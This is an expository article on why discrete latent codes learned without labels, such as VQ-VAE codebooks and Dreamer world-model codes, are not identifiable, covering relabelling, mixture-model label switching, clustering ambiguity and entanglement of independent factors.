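# Non-identifiability of discrete codes learned without labels

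## What is a discrete latent code, and what would it mean to identify it?

A discrete latent code is a value from a finite set that a neural network assigns to an input, such as a picture or a stretch of speech. No one specifies what the values should stand for. The code is called "latent" because it does not appear in the data and is learned during training. It may be a single index, such as 17, or a list of several. Engineers use these codes to compress images and sound, to give generative models symbols they can predict one at a time, and to build the internal state of agents that learn by trial and error.

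A code of this kind resembles a word in a small vocabulary, so one might ask what each code means. Training scores the network on what the whole set of codes accomplishes, and many different sets usually accomplish it equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if data could in principle determine its value. Much of what one would like to learn from a discrete code is therefore not identifiable.

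### From autoencoder to code

Most of these codes come from autoencoders, which consist of two networks. The encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a short summary $z = f(x)$, and the decoder $g$ reconstructs the input from that summary, usually imperfectly. The reconstruction loss measures the error. A common choice is the squared error $\|x - g(f(x))\|^2$, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists along with many alternatives. Training adjusts both networks to make the average loss small. Because the summary is a bottleneck, the encoder has to keep the salient aspects of the input and drop the rest. The loss depends only on inputs and their reconstructions, not on any concepts, so the method needs no labels.

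The running example is a toy world with an agent, a key and a locked door. Two binary facts describe it: *a*, the agent holds the key, and *b*, the door is open. All four combinations occur if the agent can put the key down after unlocking the door. The network receives only pictures of this world, and we hope it learns a code with two coordinates, one for each fact, or at least four distinct codes. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained codes on a similar world, the "door key" level of Minigrid, a collection of simple grid games. In that level, an agent receives pixels and has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square, so the pictures also vary with the agent's position.

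The simplest way to get a discrete code is k-means clustering. The algorithm picks *k* points as centres, assigns every data point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The code of an input is the number of its centre. With *k* = 4 and some luck, the pictures of the toy world fall into one cluster per state. Which cluster gets which number depends only on the order of the initial centres.

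Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built the same lookup into an autoencoder. Their vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) keeps a codebook, a learned table of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder outputs a vector $z_e(x)$, the model finds the nearest entry,

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|,$$

and the decoder receives $e_k$ in place of the encoder's own output. The index $k$ is the code. With squared error as the reconstruction term, the loss is

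$$L = \|x - g(e_k)\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2 ,$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. (The original paper has a log-likelihood as its first term and prints it without the minus sign that a loss needs.) The first term trains the decoder and the encoder to reconstruct. The second pulls the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry, because otherwise the outputs could keep growing while the codebook lagged behind. The weight β was 0.25 in the original experiments, and values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

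The second term is a form of k-means. For a fixed set of encoder outputs, the best position for an entry is the average of the outputs nearest to it. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the codebook as learned by a k-means-like algorithm that runs jointly with the rest of training. Ordinary k-means works on fixed points, but in a VQ-VAE the encoder moves them. Training therefore determines the grouping of the inputs as well as the centres, which gives two runs more ways to end up with different codes.

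Gradient training gets no useful signal through the choice of the nearest entry, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves $k$ unchanged and, at a boundary, switches it abruptly. The VQ-VAE therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input unaltered to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. This "straight-through" gradient is biased but works well in practice. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, show that under standard smoothness conditions the squared error this gradient introduces is at most of the order of the squared distance between $z_e(x)$ and $e_k$.

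The index $k$ is only an address. If we swap entries 1 and 3 of the codebook, every picture decodes exactly as before and all three loss terms keep their values, but every picture that was coded as 1 is now coded as 3.

### Several codes at once

Real models usually use more than one index per input. Van den Oord and colleagues encoded 128 × 128 pixel images as a 32 × 32 grid of indices into a codebook of 512 entries, which cuts the number of bits by a factor of about 42.6. Product quantisation, another way to get several codes, splits the encoder's output vector into pieces and gives each piece its own small codebook. Fang and colleagues point out that the number of possible combinations is then the product of the codebook sizes, while the number of stored entries is only their sum. Two pieces with two entries each give four combinations, which would suit the key and the door.

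The Dreamer agents, a line of game-playing and control systems, produce a similar code without a nearest-entry lookup. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, whose encoder outputs 32 separate probability distributions, each over 32 classes. The model draws one class from each distribution. Written as zeros and ones, the code is a vector of length 1,024 with 32 ones, and there are $32^{32} = 2^{160}$ possible codes. Training again uses a straight-through gradient, this time passed through the class probabilities.

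The choice of 32 classes is a design decision. In DreamerV3, the number of classes per variable grows with the size of the network, from 16 in the smallest version to 96 in the largest, with 64 in the default (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Using a discrete code is also optional. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) lists the first Dreamer as continuous and the next two as discrete. Dreamer 4 returned to continuous representations (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

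### Where the code sits in a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns the current situation into probabilities over actions. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. Some agents also contain a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, DreamerV3. At each time step $t$, the encoder turns the observation $x_t$ into a discrete code $z_t$. A recurrent network computes a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, code and action. The code and memory form the "model state", from which the world model reconstructs the observation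 and predicts the reward. Another predictor computes a prediction of the code from the memory alone, so the world model can generate imagined sequences without new observations. An actor network, which picks actions, and a critic network, which estimates returns, take the model state as input and learn from these sequences.

So the code is only one part of the state, and the memory is the other. Both the encoder producing $z_t$ and the decoder reading it have access to the memory, so the code need not repeat what the memory already holds.

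Reward also has little influence on the code in these agents. In DreamerV2, the actor and critic send no gradients back into the world model. When Hafner and colleagues blocked the gradient from image reconstruction, performance fell on 51 of 55 Atari games. Blocking the gradient from reward prediction lowered performance on 22 games, raised it on 15 and left 18 tied. Although such an agent receives rewards, it learns its codes almost without labels.

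The usefulness of a discrete code also doesn't show that its parts stand for anything. Categorical variables beat continuous Gaussian ones on 42 of the 55 games and lost on 8, and the DreamerV2 paper says the reason is unknown. Meyer and colleagues later traced the benefit more to the format, long vectors that are mostly zeros, than to discreteness itself. If they are right, the agent would do just as well even if no single variable matched a human concept.

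### Identifiability, and what "up to" means

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the model identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 ,$$

that is, if no two settings produce the same distribution of observations. Where two settings do, nothing one could compute from the data will separate them. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) puts this as a lemma: every statistic of the observations has the same distribution under both. Repeated observation helps to tell apart distributions that are close. It does nothing for distributions that coincide.

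Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is about 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 10 and σ = 20. A million flips would give a very precise estimate of the ratio but no information about the size of μ. The problem lies in the model, so a better estimation method cannot solve it. Changing the model can make μ identifiable, for example by fixing σ at 1 if there are grounds to do so.

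Most purposes don't require strict identifiability. For example, it doesn't matter that the numbering of clusters is arbitrary. The usual approach is to define an equivalence relation, written ~, that groups parameter settings one is prepared to treat as the same. Each group is an equivalence class. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) defines a model as identifiable up to ~ if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta \sim \theta'$. The simulated coin is identifiable up to a common rescaling of μ and σ. Any model is identifiable up to ~ if the classes are large enough, but the result is then uninformative. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) therefore adds that such a result is relevant only when the class is narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

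For discrete codes two versions come up often. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) works with identifiability "up to label swapping", where the observed distribution fixes everything about a hidden discrete variable except the names of its states, for almost all parameter values. For codes with several coordinates, Li and colleagues state the condition

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

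in which each learned coordinate $Z_j$ is an invertible function $\psi_j$ of exactly one true factor, and the permutation π allows for any order. (A weaker version matches whole blocks of coordinates to blocks of factors and permits mixing inside a block.) The only invertible functions of a binary variable are to leave it alone and to swap 0 with 1. In the toy world, then, this condition asks for one coordinate that tracks the key and one that tracks the door, possibly in the other order and possibly upside down.

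A plain autoencoder defines no probability distribution over its inputs, so we have to define indistinguishability by the loss. Two networks are indistinguishable if they reconstruct every input equally well.

### Five ways to depart from the intended concepts

| Departure | What happens | In the key-and-door world |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Codes or coordinates trade names, and the grouping of inputs stays the same | The first coordinate tracks the door and the second the key |
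| Recombination | The code changes one-to-one, and new coordinates mix several old ones | The second coordinate is 1 when exactly one of the two facts holds (the "exclusive or" of *a* and *b*) |
| Merging | One code covers several true states | Once the door is open, the code is the same with or without the key |
| Splitting | Several codes cover one true state | "Key held, door shut" has one code in the left half of the room and another in the right half |
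| Context dependence | The same code stands for different things in different situations | The second coordinate is 1 when the door has just changed, so 1 means "open" or "shut" depending on how the door was before |

Recombination is a separate problem from relabelling only when the code has at least two coordinates. If the code is a single index from 1 to 4, mixing *a* and *b* just renames the four indices. The number of equally good mixtures grows quickly as coordinates are added.

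A model may merge two states because the difference between them has too little effect on the loss. DreamerV2 did badly on the game Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction loss. A one-pixel key could be lost in the same way. Codebook collapse, a training failure that leaves most of the codebook unused, can also force different states to share a code.

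In principle, context-dependent codes work just as well for a Dreamer-style agent as context-independent ones. If the memory $h_t$ already records that the door was shut, a code meaning "changed" is enough to determine that the door is now open.

Several departures can occur together, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on raw speech, then assigned each code the one of 41 phonemes that most often accompanied it. This dictionary gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a random code, which is strong evidence that the codes are related to phonemes. The procedure doesn't penalize splitting, since several codes may share a phoneme. The remaining errors could come from merging or from context. A footnote in the paper raises the possibility that each code's meaning depends on the codes before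 it, in which case a more elaborate dictionary would score higher.

### Carrying information and having a meaning

Two questions about a code are easily confused. The first is whether some function, however complicated, can recover *a* and *b* from the code as a whole. The second is whether a single code or coordinate has the same meaning in every situation. If we want to speak of "the" code for a concept, that meaning must also stay the same after retraining from a different random start.

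Good reconstruction is evidence on the first question only. Merging loses information, which raises the reconstruction loss if the missing difference is visible enough in the pictures. Relabelling, recombination and splitting lose no information. Context dependence loses none for a reader who also has the context, but someone who inspects $z_t$ without $h_t$ may find no trace of the door. Task success is no better evidence of fixed meaning, since an agent can sometimes earn every reward with its symbols wrongly matched to the world (a reasoning shortcut).

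The recombined code shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Its coordinates are *a* and "exactly one of *a* and *b*". Together they determine whether the door is open, so the decoder still works perfectly. But a researcher who takes the second coordinate to mean "door open" will be right whenever the agent has no key and wrong whenever it has one. If the four states are equally common, this reading is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

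Flipping only the second coordinate of the code makes the decoder draw the same scene with only the door changed, as it would if that coordinate meant "door open". Flipping only the first coordinate changes both the key and the door, even though that coordinate matches the key in every picture.

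## Why are the numbers of clusters and codebook entries arbitrary?

Renumbering the entries in a VQ-VAE's codebook doesn't change its loss. A codebook with K entries therefore has K! equally good numberings, and the one that training produces depends on the random initialization. Someone with labels can easily resolve this ambiguity. The grouping of inputs can also be ambiguous, and labels can't always resolve that.

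### The permutation argument

Take a trained VQ-VAE with entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$ and let π be any permutation of the numbers 1 to K. Build a second model with the same encoder and decoder, but move the entry in row *j* to row π(*j*):

$$e'_{\pi(j)} = e_j .$$

Both codebooks contain the same vectors, so the vector nearest to the encoder's output $z_e(x)$ is the same in both. If it was in row *k* before, it is now in row π(*k*). The decoder therefore receives the same vector, $e'_{\pi(k)} = e_k$. The encoder's output, the chosen vector, the reconstruction and the loss are all unchanged.

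Some models have other parts that take the index as input or produce it as output. For example, a network that predicts the next code in a sequence has one row of input weights and one output score per index. If we reorder those rows and scores by the same π, the network assigns every renumbered sequence the probability it assigned the original. In a Dreamer-style agent, the code enters the next layer as a string of zeros and ones, so we have to reorder the columns of that layer's weight matrix. The argument works for any architecture as long as we apply the permutation to every part that uses the index.

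If all K entries differ, permuting them gives K! different parameter settings with the same loss, so each optimum has K! − 1 equally good copies. Four codes can be numbered in 24 ways, and 512 codes in about 3.5 × 10^1166 ways. DreamerV2 has 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Renumbering the classes within each variable and reordering the variables gives (32!)^33 versions, or about 7 × 10^1168.

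The random seed determines which of the equivalent numberings a run produces. The training updates treat all rows alike, so permuting the rows of the initial codebook gives the same trained codebook with its rows permuted. Initialization usually draws every row independently from one distribution, so all orderings of the initial rows are equally likely, and so are all numberings of the trained codes. If two runs with different seeds learn exactly the same grouping with 512 codes, the chance that code 17 covers the same inputs in both is 1 in 512, and on average only one code keeps its number.

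Within one trained model, the number 17 has a fixed role because the decoder and any network trained on the codes depend on it. But a decoder from one run can't decode the indices of another.

For k-means, *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) studies data with well-separated clusters and at least one initial centre in each. The centres then tend to stay in the clusters where they started, so their initial order decides the numbering. The proof covers only two well-separated bell curves in one dimension and does not allow for an encoder that moves the points.

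### Label switching in mixture models

Statisticians knew this symmetry long before neural codebooks existed. A mixture model describes a population made up of several groups when nobody has recorded which group each observation came from. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, give the example of halibut. The lengths of halibut of a given age closely follow a mixture of two normal distributions (bell curves), one for males and one for females. The sex of a halibut is hard to determine, so most measured fish carry no label. With *m* groups, the density of the lengths is

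$$p(x) = \alpha_1 f(x;\phi_1) + \dots + \alpha_m f(x;\phi_m),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of group *i* in the population and $\phi_i$ holds the mean and spread of its lengths. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so we can swap groups 1 and 2 without changing *p*. The measurements can reveal a group of longer fish. They can't reveal that it is "group 2", still less that it is the females.

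The symmetry causes a practical problem in Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis starts from a prior, a distribution over parameter values that represents beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. *label.switching* (2015), which describes a software package for this problem, shows that if the prior treats the groups alike, permuting them leaves the posterior unchanged. Analysts usually explore the posterior with a sampler, a program that draws parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. A sampler that works properly will move between the permuted copies of a solution, so the groups exchange labels during the run, which is called label switching.

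Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warns that the common practice of averaging posterior draws often gives nonsensical answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sex of halibut averages 100 cm and the other 120 cm. "Group 1" has a mean near 100 cm in half of the draws and near 120 cm in the other half, so averaging the draws gives about 110 cm. The same happens for "group 2", and 110 cm describes neither sex. Averaging the codebooks of two VQ-VAEs row by row would cause the same kind of problem.

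Stephens (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, found that rules for fixing the numbering, such as "group 1 is the one with the smaller mean", are sometimes inadequate. For example, ordering by mean helps little when two groups have nearly equal means and differ in spread. Codebook entries are vectors with many coordinates and have no natural order.

### When the names are the only ambiguity

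Whether the data determine everything except the groups' names depends on the family of distributions the groups come from. Henry Teicher (1963) and Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins (1968) worked out the classical theory. Finite mixtures from a family are identifiable up to relabelling exactly when the members of the family are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of finitely many different members is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero.

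The proof starts with two mixtures that have the same density. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum that is zero everywhere, so linear independence makes every weight zero. That can only happen if each group appears in both mixtures with the same share. Conversely, if some weighted sum with non-zero weights is zero everywhere, moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two different mixtures with the same density.

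Normal distributions pass the test. Far to the right, the density with the largest variance (or, if variances tie, the largest mean) exceeds all the others by an ever-growing factor. The other densities can't cancel it there, so its weight in a vanishing sum must be zero. The same reasoning then applies to the next density, and so on. The halibut model is therefore identifiable up to swapping the sexes. Some families are harder. *Identifiability of multivariate logistic mixture models* (2012) proves identifiability for logistic distributions of one variable, but for several variables it has only a special case and a conjecture.

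A single binary variable does not determine the number of clusters. In an example from the lecture notes *Mixture Models, Latent Variables and the EM Algorithm* (2009), a bank records only whether customers repay their credit cards and suspects that there are high-risk and low-risk customers. If half of them repay with probability 90% and half with probability 50%, the overall rate is 70%. A single group with a 70% repayment rate would produce the same distribution of records. The notes call this kind of ambiguity "fundamental", unlike the swapping of labels, which they call "trivial".

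A second feature doesn't solve the problem. Suppose patients fall into two equally large groups, and doctors record whether each patient has symptoms A and B. Within each group the symptoms occur independently, which makes this a mixture of Bernoulli products (a Bernoulli variable is a yes-or-no variable). Here are two sets of invented numbers:

| | Group 1: A, B | Group 2: A, B | Chance that a patient with only A is in group 1 |
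|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 50% |
| Second model | 70%, 95% | 30%, 5% | 11% |

Under both models, 34% of patients have both symptoms, 34% have neither, 16% have only A and 16% have only B. Data on these symptoms therefore can't distinguish the models, however many patients are included. But a patient with only symptom A is equally likely to be in either group under the first model, and very probably in group 2 under the second. Renaming the groups won't remove this difference, because the models differ in which patients they group together.

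More features do help. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that 2K − 1 features are enough for K groups if each feature is "strongly separable", which roughly means that its distribution differs from group to group. With fewer such features, identifiability can fail, so two groups of patients would need three such symptoms. Blischke found the same threshold in 1964 for mixtures of binomial distributions, according to *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015).

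*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows, however, that almost all parameter values of a Bernoulli mixture are identifiable up to label swapping when the number of groups is known and there are enough features. The paper gives this as the reason such models behave well in practice.

All these theorems require the analyst to assume a family of distributions. K-means has no such family. According to the lecture notes, it makes no predictions about the data, so there is no way to tell whether its clusters are right or wrong. A comparable guarantee for a neural code requires additional assumptions about how the data arose.

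### Two equally good groupings of a square

Running k-means with *k* = 2 on the four corners of a unit square means grouping the points into two clusters to minimize the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres.

- If we split the square into a left and a right pair, each centre lies halfway along a side. Every point is ½ away from its centre, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1.
- Splitting it into a top and a bottom pair also gives 1.
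- Pairing diagonal corners puts both centres in the middle of the square, and the sum is 2.
- One corner against the other three gives 4/3.

Two groupings tie for best, and they agree on at most two of the four points, however the groups are named.

In the key-and-door world, the four corners are the four states. One grouping records only whether the door is open and the other records only the state of the key, so each merges states that the other keeps apart.

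A VQ-VAE that uses a single index per picture also requires choosing the number of codes, K. With K codes, its decoder can produce only K different pictures, so the reconstruction error is the k-means objective measured on the pixels. A flexible encoder can move its outputs freely, but that doesn't change which groupings of the pictures give the smallest error.

The tie between solutions with two codes disappears with *k* = 4, when each of the four states can have its own code. With *k* = 3, the best solution merges one adjacent pair of states, and there are four pairs to choose from. More than four codes also create ambiguity if each corner is a small cloud of points. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes four clusters that an algorithm has to divide into five. It must split one of them, and which one it splits can change with the sample. Only the correct number avoids the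 problem in this example, but someone who sets a codebook size to 512 doesn't know how many distinct concepts the data contain.

### Is there a neutral definition of a good grouping?

Perhaps a better rule than k-means would always find the right groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what such a rule should satisfy. A clustering function, in his terms, receives the distances between *n* points and returns a partition, that is, a division of the points into groups. He considered three requirements:

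- Scale-invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition. Switching from metres to feet should make no difference.
- Richness: every partition is the output for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the partition stays the same.

No clustering function satisfies richness, scale-invariance and consistency when there are at least two points. If one did, then by richness it would put every point in its own group for some distances *d*, and all points in one group for some other distances *d′*. If we multiply *d′* by a number so large that the smallest resulting distance exceeds the largest distance in *d*, scale-invariance keeps all the points in one group. But the new distances also result from *d* by moving points of different groups further apart,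 so consistency requires every point to be in its own group. Kleinberg also proves the stronger result that a function with scale-invariance and consistency can never output both a partition and a finer subdivision of it.

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest groups, satisfies all but richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, and all but scale-invariance if it stops at a fixed distance. K-means with fixed *k* also violates richness, and Kleinberg shows that it violates consistency as well when there are enough points. For example, k-means with two centres may separate a large, loose group from a small, tight one. If the large group then contracts into two compact halves, k-means may separate the halves instead, even though the contraction only brought points in the same group closer together.

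In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David reject the conclusion that clustering has no coherent definition. They blame the consistency requirement, which says that a grouping must stay the same when points within a cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move farther apart. Such changes shouldn't make the old grouping worse, but they may make another grouping better than it. In their example, a division into six clusters is good at first, but after such changes a division into three looks better, as can happen when three pairs of clusters move far away from one another. *Clustering Redemption* similarly objects that when a cluster breaks into two subclusters, the natural answer would have one more cluster.

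Ackerman and Ben-David therefore replace the clustering function with a quality measure, which scores each grouping of a data set. Consistency now requires only that the changes don't make the old grouping's score worse. The three requirements are then compatible. One measure that satisfies them divides each point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios.

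The reply succeeds against the strong reading of Kleinberg's theorem, but it doesn't make groupings unique, and on the square it rules uniqueness out. Ackerman and Ben-David add a fourth requirement, that the score not depend on the identity of individual points. Reflecting the square in its diagonal preserves all distances and turns the left-right split into the top-bottom split, so every measure they accept must give both splits the same score. Without such a symmetry, different acceptable measures may still give different groupings the best score, and the user has to choose a measure.

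### What agreement between runs shows

Faced with these choices, many practitioners check stability. They cluster several samples of the same data and see whether the results agree. The comparison has to ignore the numbering, so a common measure of disagreement is the minimal matching distance,

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\,C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i))\,\},$$

the share of points on which two clusterings differ under the best renaming π. It is zero for two numberings of one grouping and ½ for the two splits of the square.

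People often choose the number of clusters by stability, or how closely the clusterings of different samples agree, because a wrong number is thought to force arbitrary splits or mergers. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál show in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this reasoning can fail. They consider algorithms that always find the best value of their objective on a sample and approach the true optimum as the sample grows. If the objective has a unique best grouping, the disagreement between clusterings tends to zero, whether or not the number of clusters is sensible. If the data have a symmetry that maps every best grouping to a different one, the disagreement does not vanish.

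In one of their examples, points are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and grouped into three clusters. One interval has to be split, and the centres 2, 13 and 15 are exactly as good as 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. Shifting a little weight from the left interval to the right makes 2, 13 and 15 the only optimum. Three clusters are then stable, although the data still consist of two clumps.

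In practice, k-means can end in different local optima, solutions that none of its steps can improve, and von Luxburg argues that this makes stability more informative than the theorem suggests. For two well-separated normal distributions and three centres, theory predicts that k-means with a suitable initialization splits one distribution about half the time and the other the rest of the time. With two centres, it reliably finds the right groups. Too many clusters therefore tend to make the result unstable, while too few may or may not. In one of her examples, k-means with two centres nearly always merges the same two of three equally large clusters. When one cluster is three times as large as each of the others, the algorithm sometimes merges a different pair.

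Von Luxburg limits these conclusions to compact clusters and to numbers of clusters closer to 10 than to 100, so they do not cover a codebook of 512 entries. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also show that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed bound on the gap between the stability of a finite sample and the true stability.

Even perfect stability across runs is weak evidence about meaning. Suppose opening the door changes 400 pixels by one unit each and picking up the key changes 4 others by the same amount. The four possible states then form a long rectangle in pixel space. With two codes, recording the door leaves a total squared error of 4, and recording the key leaves 400. An algorithm that finds the optimum will therefore record the door and lose the key in every run, because the door changes more pixels.

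Ordinary k-means is less reliable here. If its initial centres are two of the four pictures, picked at random, it groups the pictures by the key one time in three. It then stops, however large the door is, because each picture is already nearest to the centre of its own group. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that the data and the training procedure do not determine a single grouping, while agreement shows that they do, though the reason may be unrelated to the concept one is looking for.

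### What labels can repair

Arbitrary numbering causes few problems for an interpreter with labelled examples. If pictures of an open door always receive code 17 and no other pictures do, "17" means "door open" in that model, and the K! alternative numberings no longer matter. The interpreter has to match the labels to the codes again after retraining. Splitting a category across several codes requires more labels, since those codes all need the same name, but no information is lost. Labels can also resolve the ambiguity between the two models of the patients. If doctors know the true group of enough patients with only symptom A, they can see whether about 50% or about 11% belong to group 1.

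Naming the codes with labels cannot repair a grouping that merges the wrong states. Suppose the four states are equally common and a two-code model has recorded the door. The key is then present half the time under each code, so no choice of names predicts it better than chance. Another run may have recorded the key instead, in which case the same labels would name its codes perfectly. Codes with several coordinates are ambiguous in a further way, because the coordinates can mix facts without losing any of them.

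## Why can learned factors be mixed without changing the data they explain?

A code with several coordinates is disentangled if each coordinate varies with only one factor of the data. A popular way to look for such codes without labels is to train a network whose coordinates vary independently. Independence does not guarantee disentanglement, because one can usually mix independent factors into new ones that are also independent and explain exactly the same data.

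### The theorem for continuous factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for factors that vary continuously, such as brightness or position. Their Theorem 1 applies to any $d > 1$ random factors $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with a density of the form $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$, which makes the factors independent. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible values of $\mathbf{z}$ onto itself such that

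$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } \mathbf{u},$$

$$P(\mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{u}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \le \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{u}.$$

The first line means that a small change in any one old factor changes every new coordinate. The second means that the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the old factors, so they are independent too.

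The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $g_i(z_i) = P(Z_i \le z_i)$, where $Z_i$ is a fresh draw of the same factor. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was.
2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. Call this step $h$. The factors now form a round cloud of points, with the same density in every direction.
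3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the cloud, which looks the same afterwards, but each new coordinate is now a weighted sum of all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

The full map is $f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$. For $A$, Locatello and colleagues use reflections $I - 2vv^{T}$, where $v$ is a unit vector whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries all equal $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Every α between 0 and ½ works, so the family is infinite.

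With two factors and α = 0.2, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the brightness of the toy world and the agent's horizontal position both vary evenly between 0 and 1. A scene with brightness 0.5 and position 0.5 keeps these values under $f$. If we raise only the brightness, to 0.84, both new coordinates change, to 0.72 and 0.21, even though the agent has not moved.

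We can't determine from the pictures which coordinates are the real ones. If a decoder $G$ draws a picture from $\mathbf{z}$, a second decoder can take $f(\mathbf{z})$, undo $f$ and then apply $G$. The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data isn't enough to distinguish them. Yet a code that is disentangled with respect to $\mathbf{z}$ is entangled with respect to $f(\mathbf{z})$.

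The basic insight dates from 1999 and comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as single voices from recordings of a crowded room. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, even strongly dependent ones, some function $g(x_1, x_2)$ is independent of $x_1$. One such function is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. If independence were the only requirement, any observed quantity, such as the value of a single pixel, could therefore count as one of the underlying factors.

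Locatello and colleagues credit this work and describe their addition as an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. In their theorem, none of the original factors remains as a coordinate, whereas the percentile example keeps $x_1$ unchanged.

Both results depend on flexible decoders. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if the data are a linear mixture of the factors, non-normal factors can be recovered, and only factors with normal distributions leave the rotation undetermined. A nonlinear decoder can absorb steps 1 and 2 of the construction, so the shape of the distributions can no longer be used to identify the true factors.

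The theorem covers only independent factors, though the paper predicts a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires the factors to have a density, which yes-or-no facts don't have, so discrete codes need a separate argument.

### Counting the codes for the key and the door

In the key-and-door world, *a* means the agent holds the key and *b* means the door is open. The exclusive or, *a* XOR *b*, is 1 when exactly one of these statements is true.

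| State | *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, door shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, door shut | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No key, door open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key, door open | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two bits can give four states four different codes in 4! = 24 ways. In each of them, a single bit divides the states into two pairs, and there are only three ways to do that, namely by *a*, by *b* or by *a* XOR *b*. A code that keeps all four states apart has to use two different divisions. That leaves three pairs of coordinates:

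- *a* and *b*
- *a* and *a* XOR *b*
- *b* and *a* XOR *b*

Each pair gives eight codings, since we can put its coordinates in either order and swap 0 and 1 in each. Eight of the 24 codings therefore differ from the intended one only by harmless relabelling, and the other 16 replace one of the facts with the exclusive or of the two.

If the four states are equally common, each column of the table is 1 with probability 1/2, and any two columns are independent. The three pairs therefore have the same statistics. Logic gives no reason to prefer one pair either, because *b* is the exclusive or of *a* and *a* XOR *b*. Someone who took the mixed pair as basic would describe the open door as a mixture.

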